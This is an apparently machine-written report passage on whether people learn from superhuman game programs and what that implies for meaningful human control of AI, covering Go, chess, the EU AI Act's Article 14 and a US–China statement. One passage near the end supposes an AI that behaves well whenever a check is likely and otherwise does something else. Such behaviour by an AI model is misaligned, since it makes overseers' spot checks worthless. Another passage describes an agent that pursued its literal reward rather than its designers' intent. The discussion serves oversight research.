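The studies tested the effect of winning less thoroughly. The chess players were not assigned to win or lose, and in Honor of Kings the difference in wins was small. The results for the retrained agents show that players will accept a slightly lower win rate when they get something else they want. They might respond differently to a partner that lost most of its matches, however helpful it was.

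Only the StarCraft players and the chess players rated their trust in a named game opponent or partner, and neither study linked those ratings to whether players accepted advice. In Honor of Kings, the agent often gave way to its human partner, as Sheever's bot had. It left monsters for her and stayed close when she went after a highlight, so the players' liking for it is weak evidence that they would defer to it.

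## Whether players learn from the machine or only copy it

A player may like and trust a helpful agent for years without learning anything from it. If she does learn, she may get better at playing without the agent, predicting what it will do, or telling when it is wrong.

A player can gain one of these abilities without the others. A chess student who memorises an engine's first 15 moves in an opening will play that opening better, but may have no idea what the engine would do in a position she hasn't studied. Someone who could predict the engine perfectly would also predict its mistakes, but might not recognise them as mistakes. A single score can also reflect more than one of these abilities. Hanabi participants who scored higher in later games may have improved at Hanabi or got used to their partner.

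Most research on learning from game programs measures how well people play without help, which matters only indirectly for overseeing an agent. The ability to predict the agent's moves matters more directly, because a person who knows what the agent usually does can notice when it does something else. To decide whether to overrule the agent, she also has to judge whether it is wrong.

### Better moves after AlphaGo

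Professional Go players clearly started to play better once superhuman programs appeared. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. For each one, the superhuman program KataGo picked its own best move in the same position and estimated the chance of winning after either move. The researchers then calculated

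decision quality = 100% − (chance of winning after KataGo's move − chance of winning after the professional's move)

If KataGo's move gives a 55% chance of winning and the professional's gives 52%, the decision quality is 97%. KataGo simulated 10,000 continuations for each decision, or 58 billion in all.

The researchers measured novelty by finding the first move in each game that produced a sequence not seen in any earlier game in their collection. They subtracted that move's number from 60, so a game that left known sequences at move 10 scored 50. They looked only at the first 60 moves because earlier work had found that players learned from AI mainly in that part of the game. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) reports that games between Korean professionals last 216 moves on average, so most of a typical game lies outside the analysis.

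The quality of Go players' decisions changed little in the 66 years before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016, then rose sharply after that match and the release of other superhuman programs in 2017. The novelty of their play had been falling, as one would expect when each year's games add to the stock of known sequences, but it jumped at about the same time.

The paper's regression connects the two changes. The table shows the average move quality it implies, in percentage points relative to a familiar move before 2016.

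| | Familiar moves | Novel moves |
|---|---|---|
| Before superhuman programs | 0 | −0.61 |
| After | +0.60 | +0.50 |

Professionals' novel moves improved by 1.11 points and their familiar ones by 0.60. Novel moves had been about 0.6 points worse than familiar ones on average, and afterwards they were still about 0.1 points worse. Professionals thus became more original with very little loss in move quality.

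### Understanding or memory

Shin and colleagues tested whether professionals could have achieved all this by memorising what the programs played. The improvement remained when they excluded the roughly 40% of professionals' moves that matched KataGo's choice. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, although 99% of games no longer followed any earlier sequence by move 21. Replies improved even when the opponent had just departed from KataGo's choice, where a memorised sequence should have run out. The researchers also added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the collection, dated just before the superhuman programs appeared. If professionals had been copying their novel sequences from programs, many of those sequences would no longer have counted as new, but the jump in novelty hardly changed.

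Shin and colleagues conclude that memorisation cannot be the whole explanation. Their tests support this well for long sequences but less well for fragments. Go players learn standard corner patterns, called joseki, and a player who has memorised one can use it to find a good move in a position that they count as new. A move that differs from KataGo's first choice may still come from another program or be KataGo's second choice. Professionals who prepare with a program can also look up the best replies to likely deviations. Even the 600,000 added moves would fill only about 10,000 openings of 60 moves, a tiny sample of what programs can play.

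Comparing Go before and after 2016 also cannot rule out other causes of improvement, such as better online training. The review *Computers and chess masters* describes a natural experiment that helps address this problem. Go players in the Korean army, who had no access to an open-source superhuman program, did not improve significantly, while players with access did. This makes it much more likely that the programs caused the improvement. But players with access could memorise as well as understand, so the improvement could come from either.

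Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, looked beyond the opening to the first 200 moves of professional games played from 1980 to 2026. They measured how strongly the fights in different parts of the board depend on one another. KataGo predicted who would end up owning each part of the board, then predicted again after the researchers added a stone at a random point. If the prospects of two groups of stones shifted together, the researchers recorded a link between them, which was stronger if the groups were close together. They combined the links into one number called tension (the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of links). When tension is high, a single move can affect many parts of the board.

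Tension in professional games was fairly steady until 2007, rose from about 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019 and has stayed high since. It is now close to the level in games between strong programs. Memorising openings does not teach a player how to coordinate several fights at move 150, so these results support the idea that professionals have learned something more general than sequences of moves.

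However, tension describes a style of play, and beginners' games have even more of it than professionals' games. In balanced positions, professionals made more errors as the middle game went on, while programs' error rates seemed to stay low. Professionals now enter complicated positions more like those in engine games, but they handle them less well than engines do. The rise in tension began about eight years before AlphaGo's victory, when no program could beat a professional on even terms, so superhuman programs cannot have caused all of it.

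In *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, Beheim (2025) studied the very first moves of 118,348 games played between 1600 and 2024 and found that AI had disrupted them only modestly and briefly. This is compatible with the jump in novelty, because professionals can begin a game as they always did and depart from tradition a few moves later.

Professionals' moves have also come to match the programs' more often. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes a steep increase since 2017 and suggests that people copy the programs' solutions and pass them on. A player who agrees with a program more often can presumably predict it better, but none of these studies tested whether professionals could recognise a program's mistakes.

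### Feedback after wins and losses

On the website Lichess, ordinary chess players can have Stockfish, a superhuman engine, analyse every move of a finished game for free. In *Who Benefits from AI?*, Riedl and Bogert followed 52,251 people through up to 50 games each against bots. They estimate that players requested an analysis after 21% of wins and only 11% of losses, although they can usually learn more from a loss.

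In the abstract of an earlier version of *Effects of AI Feedback on Learning, the Skill Gap, and Intellectual Diversity*, Riedl and Bogert stated that feedback on successes lowers later performance and feedback on failures raises it. Their revised paper no longer supports this as a causal claim. In a simple comparison, each analysed loss was associated with an increase of 0.05 points in later accuracy, and each analysed win with a decrease of 0.05. When the researchers adjusted for motivation, both effects fell to zero. Players who study their losses tend to be keen, and would apparently have improved without the analysis.

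Even the unadjusted effects are small. A player who analysed ten defeats would gain half a point of accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 100 where the average is 88 and the standard deviation is 6.5.

Riedl and Bogert's adjustment assumes that two things affected whether players used the analysis but not how hard they tried. These were whether a player had ever tried the feature before and how many games other people analysed that day. But keen players probably discover the feature sooner, and people who play on busy days may differ from those who play on quiet ones, so the true effect may not be exactly zero. Still, players who chose to use the engine after their games did not clearly learn from it, whereas in the chess-club experiment, students learned less when they could ask for moves during a game.

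A player rated about 300 points higher had roughly 23% higher odds of analysing a defeat with the engine. The stronger half of players also gained more accuracy per analysed game (0.037 points, against 0.021 for the weaker half). Riedl and Bogert conclude that access to the engine widens the skill gap. But these two figures are not adjusted for motivation, so the stronger players might have improved more anyway.

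The researchers also found that the analysis made play less varied. They measured the variety of openings on the site around 42 updates, 24 of which mentioned the analysis feature in their release notes. Variety fell by 0.14 standard deviations in the 15 days after those 24 updates and rose by 0.19 after the other 18. When they compared the 30 days before and after, the fall was 0.27. The 15-day fall is barely statistically significant (p = 0.043), and the conclusion depends on the updates having led more people to use the analysis. Players who had analysed more games were also more likely to repeat an opening they had recently played.

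This is compatible with the rise in novelty among Go professionals, because a game can diverge early from all previously recorded games even if every professional is playing similar new moves. Beheim finds that the diversity of Go openings has declined recently. He connects the decline with a change in who plays whom, from many small groups of players to a few large ones.

### Practice against a machine

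Before chess engines were superhuman, people used them mostly as opponents, and this helped them play better. *Training with AI* (Gaessler and Piezunka, 2023) tested the effect using the fact that chess computers went on sale in Western Europe in 1977 but were practically unavailable in the Soviet Union until 1989. Western players gained an advantage of about 11 Elo points while only they had the machines, and lost it once Soviet players had them too. An 11-point gain raises a player's expected score against a previously equal opponent from 50% to about 51.6%.

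The published version of Gaessler and Piezunka's study covers more than 20,000 players and 500,000 tournament games. The researchers did not know who owned a chess computer, so the gain they report is an average over everyone in a region. People who trained with a computer probably gained more. Only players weaker than the best computer on sale at the time improved. The earliest models played like amateurs at best, so at first they could not teach strong players much.

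Chess computers helped weaker players catch up. *AI, ageing and brain-work productivity* reports that AI also narrowed the gap in ability among professional shogi (Japanese chess) players of the same age. On Lichess, however, stronger players seemed to pull ahead. One possible reason is that early chess computers replaced human practice partners, who were scarce. Players with few chess events nearby gained the most from these machines. Everyone on Lichess has the engine, so the benefit there may depend on who studies their defeats.

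Training with machines also had a drawback. In games between Western and Soviet players, those with access to chess computers benefited less from their opponents' blunders. Gaessler and Piezunka think this is because computers do not get tired or lose concentration, so people who train with them get little practice at exploiting sudden lapses. They suggest that players might learn more from a training program that occasionally blundered as a human does.

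A person who rarely sees a training partner blunder might also be slow to notice when a strong agent makes a mistake. The experiment gives only indirect support for this, because the blunders came from human opponents. Engine mistakes are different and may follow a pattern. Ljubičić, who knew his engines' habits, could tell when their plans were failing. Long practice with an engine could make someone better at spotting that engine's errors but worse at spotting those of a tired human opponent.

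### Teaching grandmasters AlphaZero's ideas

DeepMind researchers have directly tested whether people can learn to predict a superhuman agent. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked inside AlphaZero, which learned chess entirely through self-play, for ideas that human players do not have (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*).

AlphaZero's neural network represents each chess position as a long list of numbers, z. The researchers compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with a worse line it had considered. They then searched for a list of weights v, with as few large entries as possible, such that at every step

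v · z(preferred line) ≥ v · z(worse line)

The weights represent something that the preferred line has more of, such as active pieces, and the researchers call this a concept. To count as teachable, a concept had to help a weaker version of AlphaZero choose the stronger version's moves in new positions. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates. The researchers then dropped the 27.1% of remaining concepts that they could reconstruct just as well from human games.

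Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part. Each first solved puzzles covering three or four concepts, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody named or explained the concepts to them.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
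| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed his bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero moved the bishop two squares further, which provoked a pawn move in front of the enemy king, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move weakened the king just enough for White to sacrifice the queen for a bishop and a knight several moves later. Without the pawn move, the sacrifice would have lost. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of the first four puzzles and two of the four new ones.

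The improvement is probably real, though less certain than the paper suggests. Across the 13 concepts, the grandmasters solved an average of 0.85 more puzzles per concept, and Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12. But scores rose for eight concepts, stayed level for three and fell for two, and with that much variation the standard error cannot be below about 0.3. There was also no comparison group, and the grandmasters may simply have realised that the puzzles had strange answers and started looking for strange moves. The researchers acknowledge this but think players this strong look for such moves anyway.

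A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's, so the experiment tested whether grandmasters could predict the agent. They may also have become better players, because AlphaZero's moves are usually strong, but the experiment included no games to test this. The puzzles also could not show whether the grandmasters had learned to spot AlphaZero's errors, because anyone who correctly rejected one of its faulty plans would have scored zero for that puzzle. The researchers could test for this skill by including positions that AlphaZero misjudges and asking the grandmasters which of its solutions they believed.

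The quiz teams described earlier did get better at judging their advisers, but those agents were far from superhuman.

### Studying with an engine

After his 2016 match against AlphaGo, Lee Sedol said it had made him doubt whether the moves he knew were right: "AlphaGo made me realize that I must study Go more." Professionals have since adopted many of the programs' ideas. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes David Silver, one of AlphaGo's creators, as saying that players now study the corner patterns AlphaGo's successor discovered, and that these patterns have become the norm in top competitions.

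Players can adopt a pattern without understanding it, and Go players copied human authorities long before they could copy programs. Beheim describes an eighth move that had been growing in popularity and winning a respectable share of games. In 1996 Go Seigen, one of the strongest players of the twentieth century, called it poor, and it soon disappeared from professional play. A professional who stops playing a corner pattern today because a program rates it two points lower may also be following an authority without understanding why.

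For weaker players, even a correct evaluation can be hard to use. An engine may judge a position to be winning on the assumption that both sides will find the best moves from there. Barthelemy (2025), in *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans*, modelled how likely a player is to follow such a line. The chance of finding the best move at each step is

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−Δ/Δ₀))

where Δ is how much better the best move is than the second best, in hundredths of a pawn, and Δ₀ is the smallest difference the player can reliably see. Barthelemy sets Δ₀ at 100 for beginners and 10 for experts. If the best move is half a pawn better at each of eight steps, counting both sides' moves, a beginner finds each one 62% of the time and all eight only 2% of the time. An expert finds all eight 95% of the time.

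Barthelemy applied this model to 100 games from the 2023 World Rapid Championship. On average, the lines were about as hard for a simulated beginner as a guess with odds between 1 in 64 and 1 in 128. He concludes that engine evaluations often have limited practical value for players below expert level.

No beginners took part, and the games came from elite players, whose positions may be unusually difficult. The model also counts any departure from the best line as a failure. When two moves are almost equally good, a beginner will often miss the better one but lose little. The model is most convincing for positions where a single mistake loses the advantage.

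In *Hand versus chip*, the English grandmaster Jonathan Speelman (2025) similarly warns strong players that when preparing openings with engines, "you must direct them rather than be swept along". An engine may be right that a wild position is good, but that helps little if the opponent plays a move the player hasn't analysed. When Speelman watches games online, he often turns the engine on for a second or so to see its evaluation, then turns it off and tries to work out the reason himself. He also recommends discussing a game with the opponent before consulting the engine, since the opponent had ideas at the board too.

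Speelman describes how top players use their engines to surprise each other. They look further down the engine's list for moves an opponent might have overlooked, and analyse them at home. A player who reaches such a position is in effect a centaur, a human teamed with an engine, facing an unaided human. But the opponent will usually leave the analysed lines eventually, and then the prepared player has only the ideas she remembers. At the 2024 Candidates Tournament in Toronto, Praggnanandhaa Rameshbabu surprised Ian Nepomniachtchi with this kind of preparation. Speelman writes that Praggnanandhaa went from centaur to rider and finally to "a mere pedestrian" because Nepomniachtchi defended so stubbornly.

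## What the findings imply for keeping people in control

A chess player who copies her engine's moves still makes every move herself, and the moves count as hers under the rules. But if she can't tell a good recommendation from a bad one, the engine's recommendations determine how the game goes. People who oversee AI systems at work can likewise take part in every decision without controlling any of them.

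### What meaningful human control requires

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from debates about autonomous weapons, where critics argued that someone who presses a button whenever a machine recommends it does not really control the weapon. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave an influential account of such control with two conditions. The tracking condition is that the system responds to the relevant human reasons, so that it would act differently if those reasons changed. The tracing condition is that its actions can be traced to at least one designer or operator who understands what it can do and can answer for its effects.

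Suppose a centaur player needs only a draw to win a tournament. If her engine keeps recommending risky attempts to win the game, it fails the tracking condition. If it plays for a draw, but nobody involved understands when it wrongly rates a position as safe, the tracing condition fails.

Neither condition requires a person to approve every action. A car's automatic brakes can meet both conditions even though the driver has no time to approve the braking. Approving hundreds of recommendations without being able to assess them does not meet either condition.

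To meet the two conditions, someone who oversees a system while it runs needs information about what the system is doing, time to consider it, the competence to judge it, the authority to overrule the system, and the willingness to use that authority. If she lacks any one of these, she may be present but not in control.

### Information and time

The Hanabi experiments give the best evidence that information matters. People scored higher with agents whose hints they could take at face value, which shows that understanding a partner helps people cooperate with it. But nobody measured whether it helped them catch the partner's mistakes. Knowing an adviser's record can also help. People who had relied too much on a weak adviser to spot lies in a game show recovered once they learned how weak it was.

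Explanations are a less dependable kind of information. Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, asked 302 people to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each participant made a decision, saw an AI's verdict and could then change their answer. Some also saw an explanation by ChatGPT, which had not produced the verdict but was asked to justify it, and could have argued for either answer about the same review.

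These explanations still seemed to help people use the advice slightly better, perhaps because a weak argument for a wrong verdict made it easier to reject. However, the explanations did not show how the system had reached its verdict. An overseer who finds one convincing has learned only that someone can make a good case for the verdict.

The games provide suggestive cases about the effect of time, but no experiments. Ljubičić caught his engines' mistake in correspondence chess, where he had days for each move, while Lian Xiao used up his hour trying to understand AlphaGo. The two cases also differed in many other ways.

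Haduong and Smith tested the effect of time pressure directly by offering participants a 50-cent bonus for answering correctly within 30 seconds on a third of the reviews. Participants took about 20 seconds on average, compared with 30 without a limit, so they hurried more than they needed to, and their accuracy fell. Under the limit, those who saw explanations also corrected fewer of their own mistakes when the AI was right and abandoned more of their right answers when it was wrong, but the statistical analysis confirmed only the fall in accuracy.

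The researchers chose the reviews in this experiment so that the AI was right about exactly half of them. The results therefore can't show how hurrying affects someone working with a very strong system. Accepting such a system's advice in a hurry would usually do no harm, but the person would be less likely to catch the rare mistakes that are the reason for having an overseer.

### Competence, authority and willingness

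The quiz teams provide fairly strong evidence that people judge advice well when an answer is much easier to check than to find, but this evidence covers only questions of that kind. In Connect Four, where a move's consequences appear later, participants stopped questioning the strongest agent.

Working with a system may also weaken the skills a person needs to oversee it. The chess-club experiment is the strongest evidence from games, though it tested only how well students played alone.

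Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found a similar effect after only about ten minutes. In their first experiment, participants worked through 12 fraction problems, either alone or with an AI assistant that had the solutions, and then did three more without help. Those who had used the assistant solved 57% of these three problems and skipped 20%, while the others solved 73% and skipped 11%.

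This comparison may have been unfair, because Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and the assistant could help weak participants pass that test. In a second experiment, they screened everyone beforehand, without the assistant's help. Among the 585 people they analysed, the gap shrank to six percentage points (71% against 77%), and the difference in skipping could have been due to chance.

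The remaining gap is more likely due to a difference in practice than to forgetting, since people don't forget fractions in ten minutes. The people without the assistant had just practised solving problems, while most of those with it had practised much less, since 61% said they had used it mainly to get answers. Those who had used it this way solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked it for hints or clarification solved 76%, about as many as people who had worked alone. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so the difference between these two groups may have other causes, although both had done about equally well on the screening test. If practice is the reason, overseers who mostly review a system's answers will need to work regularly without it to stay able to judge them.

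Game experiments provide little evidence about authority, because the rules of a game settle it in advance. A centaur player can reject any move without justifying herself, and a Dota 2 player cannot overrule the bots on her team. The Overcooked experiment varied how much control players had, but mainly measured what they thought of their partner. At work, someone who overrules a system may have to explain herself if the system turns out to have been right. Haduong and Smith cite a survey of managers by Gazit and colleagues in which the pressure of responsibility led to less appropriate reliance on AI. People may therefore not use their authority for reasons that no game experiment included.

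The evidence on people's willingness to overrule an AI is better, but mixed. Chess students asked the AI for moves more and more often even though they knew it would harm their play, and some Hanabi players stopped trying to understand their AI partner. Yet professional recruiters were willing to overrule even an AI that was always right, so their overrides were mistakes.

### Choosing the goal and leaving the moves

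A person can let a machine decide how to pursue a goal and still choose the goal herself. A player may reasonably let an engine choose her moves while she decides whether to gamble on a win, settle for a draw or aim for the kind of position she enjoys. The engine is better than she is at finding moves, but that skill is no guide to what she wants from the game.

This division works if she can express her goal in a way that gets the system to pursue it and can tell whether the system has succeeded. Both were true in Overcooked, where players could adjust their partner's behaviour and see the change at once. In Honor of Kings, players could see from their own results that the retrained agents were helping them with the goals they had named.

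Expressing a goal is harder than it looks. When the Honor of Kings researchers rewarded an agent simply for its partner's results, it followed the partner around and won far fewer matches. The agent was pursuing what its reward specified, which was not quite what its designers wanted. They discovered the difference because they could measure its win rate. Without that measure, someone would have had to watch the agent and recognise that following a partner everywhere is poor play.

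Judging the result can require skill that the person lacks. In Edwards's correspondence game, a weaker player who had asked her engine for an extra pawn would have been satisfied with castling, without realising that the ending was a draw. She could have found out by playing on. Someone who asks an AI system to design a bridge can't safely wait to see whether it falls down. She needs engineers who can judge the design beforehand, or another way to check it that doesn't depend on the system.

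Some goals also limit how a person can pursue them. A Diplomacy player who wants a lasting alliance cannot leave every move to an adviser, because it may recommend a move her ally would see as hostile. To keep control of her goal, she has to check at least the moves that affect the ally, which requires understanding how the ally will interpret them.

### What carries over from games

Most games have a clear score, so players and researchers can see whether a decision helped. In much other work, people disagree about what counts as a good result. An adviser on housing policy might increase construction but also raise rents in one district, and no score determines whether that is a success. The finding that players liked helpful agents more than stronger ones is more worrying in such work, because no ranking would show that the popular system was worse.

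Games also give quick feedback. Quiz teams could mute a bad agent because they heard the correct answers as they played. When feedback arrived several rounds late, as in the naval game with two advisers, players seemed to correct the wrong decisions. A doctor or a loan officer may wait months or years to learn whether a recommendation was right, and may never find out what would have happened otherwise. People in these jobs would probably take longer to recognise a poor system than the players did.

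The experiments involved small bonuses, so they offer little guidance on how people would act when a mistake could kill someone. People may take more care, but they may also become more afraid of overruling the machine.

The largest difference may be that agents in team games share the player's goal. Their mistakes are accidents, which makes their record useful evidence. Suppose a person checks 300 of a system's decisions at random and finds no errors. A system that erred 1% of the time would pass all 300 checks with probability

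0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

so she has good reason to think the error rate is lower than that. This reasoning assumes that the decisions she didn't check resemble those she did. A system with a different goal could behave well whenever a check was likely and do something else at other times, and its perfect record would then say little about the decisions that matter. Among the game studies, only the games of deception chess came close to this problem, and their dishonest advisers were people.

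The causes behind the findings are more likely to apply outside games than the numbers are. People in other settings also make less effort when a helper is good, misread partners whose habits they don't know, and judge advice better when they can check it. But the response rates from Honor of Kings are no basis for predicting how often a surgeon would follow an AI's advice.

### Making people think first

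Designers can try to reduce over-reliance by making people think before they accept advice, which psychologists call cognitive forcing. A program might delay its advice, show it only on request, or make the user commit to an answer first. Haduong and Smith cite work by Rastogi and colleagues in which delaying the advice reduced anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to what one sees first.

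Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, tested several of these measures. Participants looked at two photographs of faces and decided whether they showed the same man. An AI system, which was right about 92.5% of the pairs, also gave a verdict. Participants knew that it could be wrong, but not how often, and never learned whether their answers were right. The AI was more accurate than the participants, but it does not count as superhuman here because Kokje and colleagues did not compare it with the best human face-matchers.

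In the first experiment, 80 people saw the AI's verdict automatically for half of the pairs and could press a key to see it for the other half. They pressed the key 27% of the time. They followed the verdict more often when they had requested it than when it appeared automatically, probably because they requested it when they were unsure. When they didn't request it, they avoided many of the AI's errors but also missed its correct answers. Their overall accuracy did not measurably change.

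In the second experiment, 77 people always saw the AI's verdict on each pair of faces. For half of the pairs, they could also ask for a percentage showing how similar the AI rated the two faces. They asked 13% of the time, and then agreed with the AI less than when the percentage appeared automatically. They had apparently asked because they already doubted the verdict, and a single number did not reassure them. As a result, they rejected more correct verdicts. The AI gave too few wrong verdicts to show whether asking also helped people reject those.

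In the third experiment, 86 people made their own decision first and saw the AI's verdict only if it differed from theirs. The table compares this selective advice with advice that was always visible. All figures are shares of all decisions.

| Type of error | Advice always visible | Advice only after disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected a correct verdict | 5.6% | 4.0% |
| Accepted a wrong verdict they had seen | 2.1% | 0.9% |
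| Made the same mistake as the AI, so saw no verdict | | 1.9% |
| All errors | 7.7% | 6.8% |

By this count, selective advice reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. Yet Kokje and colleagues conclude that measures of this kind reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance. The conclusions differ mostly because they use different denominators. When participants had committed to a wrong answer and the AI correctly contradicted them, they kept their answer 41% of the time. When advice was always visible, participants rejected only about 6% of correct verdicts. The two figures are not directly comparable, because selective advice showed correct verdicts only to people who had already made a mistake, presumably on harder pairs. But the 41% does show that people who have made up their minds are reluctant to accept a correction.

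Participants given selective advice also ended up agreeing with the AI more often when it was wrong, 38% of the time compared with 28% when its advice was always visible. They could make the same mistake as the AI independently or abandon a right answer after seeing the AI's answer. In the first case, they saw no disagreement that could have warned them.

With selective advice, participants were right 93.2% of the time, slightly more often than the AI alone. The difference between the two ways of showing advice was small and could be due to chance, but participants did better with either than with no advice.

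People's reluctance to accept the AI's verdicts would do more harm if the AI were better. Suppose it were wrong about only 0.75% of pairs, a tenth as many, and participants behaved as before. They would still reject enough correct verdicts to be wrong in about 4.6% of decisions, six times as often as the AI alone. In practice they would probably adjust somewhat, because earlier face-matching research cited by Kokje and colleagues found that people follow an accurate system more, even if nobody tells them how accurate it is.

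Kokje and colleagues suggest delaying advice in high-risk work such as passport control, where scepticism is valuable, but note that when a system greatly outperforms people, rejecting its correct advice becomes the bigger concern. These points conflict when a superhuman system is used in high-risk work. Whether to delay its advice then depends on which error does more harm, for example letting an impostor through or detaining a traveller with a genuine passport.

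Raising the stakes for the overseer is not a dependable remedy either. Haduong and Smith expected people to use advice more carefully if they lost money for mistakes, so for some reviews they deducted 80 cents for every wrong answer. With this penalty, participants who saw ChatGPT's explanations stuck with a right answer 8% less often when the advice was wrong, and those without explanations did so 6% less often. These drops were not statistically reliable, but the results showed no sign of the expected improvement.

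### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, on human oversight, mentions over-reliance by name. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as amended up to July 2026. The article applies to high-risk systems, which include AI for sorting job applications, so it would cover a system like the one in Dell'Acqua's experiment. It requires that people be able to oversee such systems "effectively" while they are in use. The table lists the article's requirements beside the five needs.

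| Need | What overseers must be able to do | What the article leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Understand the system's abilities and limits, and interpret its output | Whether they can tell how reliable it is in a particular case |
| Time | Nothing specific | How long they have for each decision |
| Competence | Monitor the system and detect anomalies | How many errors they must actually catch |
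| Authority | Disregard, override or reverse any output, and stop the system | What happens to them if they overrule it wrongly |
| Willingness | Remain aware that people tend to over-rely on such systems | Whether awareness changes what they do |

Knowing that an AI can be wrong is a weak safeguard against following its bad advice. Participants in the face-matching and hotel-review experiments knew this, and the hotel participants had even seen the AI make a mistake during practice, but both groups still accepted wrong advice. The article also warns only against relying too much on AI. The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment lost more by rejecting good advice than by accepting bad advice, and someone overseeing a system more capable than they are could easily do the same.

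Article 14 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which picks people out from a distance by features such as their faces. Nobody may act on an identification unless at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for police, border and asylum work if they consider it disproportionate.

The face-matching results give a rough idea of what a second checker adds, although they come from one-to-one comparisons. If each checker independently accepted 28% of the wrong verdicts, both would accept only about 8%. But if each also independently rejected 6% of the correct verdicts, at least one of them would reject about 12%. The real benefit would probably be smaller, because a pair of faces that fools one person is likely to fool another. The checkers also need to work separately, since a second checker who sees that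 a colleague has confirmed the match may just agree.

Article 14 does not yet apply. The rules take effect on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in an annex to the Act, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The EU adopted these later dates in July in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), partly because the technical standards for high-risk systems were late. By October only one of these standards, on quality management, had appeared, so companies have no official standard yet for turning Article 14 into concrete tests.

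Article 14 requires that the person overseeing the system be able to understand, monitor and overrule it, so a formal human presence would not be enough. But the duty is mainly to make oversight possible. A company could provide clear displays, a warning about automation bias and a stop button, and the overseer could still approve everything. A separate article of the Act, on organisations that use these systems, covers the competence and authority of overseers. Neither article sets a minimum share of errors that people must catch.

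### What the American and Chinese statements require

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described an agreement on military AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He said that humans should always take part in "any military decisions that SI makes" (SI is the administration's abbreviation for "super intelligence"). He also gave a narrower version, saying both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

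A commander could launch an operation herself and then let a system choose hundreds of targets without her. This would meet the narrower version but not the broader one.

Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) gives a different account, in which Xi said the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". This covers all AI, but Xinhua presents it as Xi's proposal rather than a joint commitment, and does not mention military decisions. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump rejected global AI regulation at about the same time, so an international regulator is unlikely to define either phrase soon.

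Formal presence could easily satisfy Bessent's wording. An officer who approves each of a system's recommendations within two seconds is involved in every decision. The Hanabi players who had given up on their partner but kept taking their turns were involved too. "Under human control" suggests something stronger, but without a definition nobody can check whether a country has achieved it. A government could point to an officer with a stop button, even if she had neither the time nor the knowledge to decide when to press it. Bessent's wording covers at most one of the five needs, authority, and only if the person involved is free to refuse.
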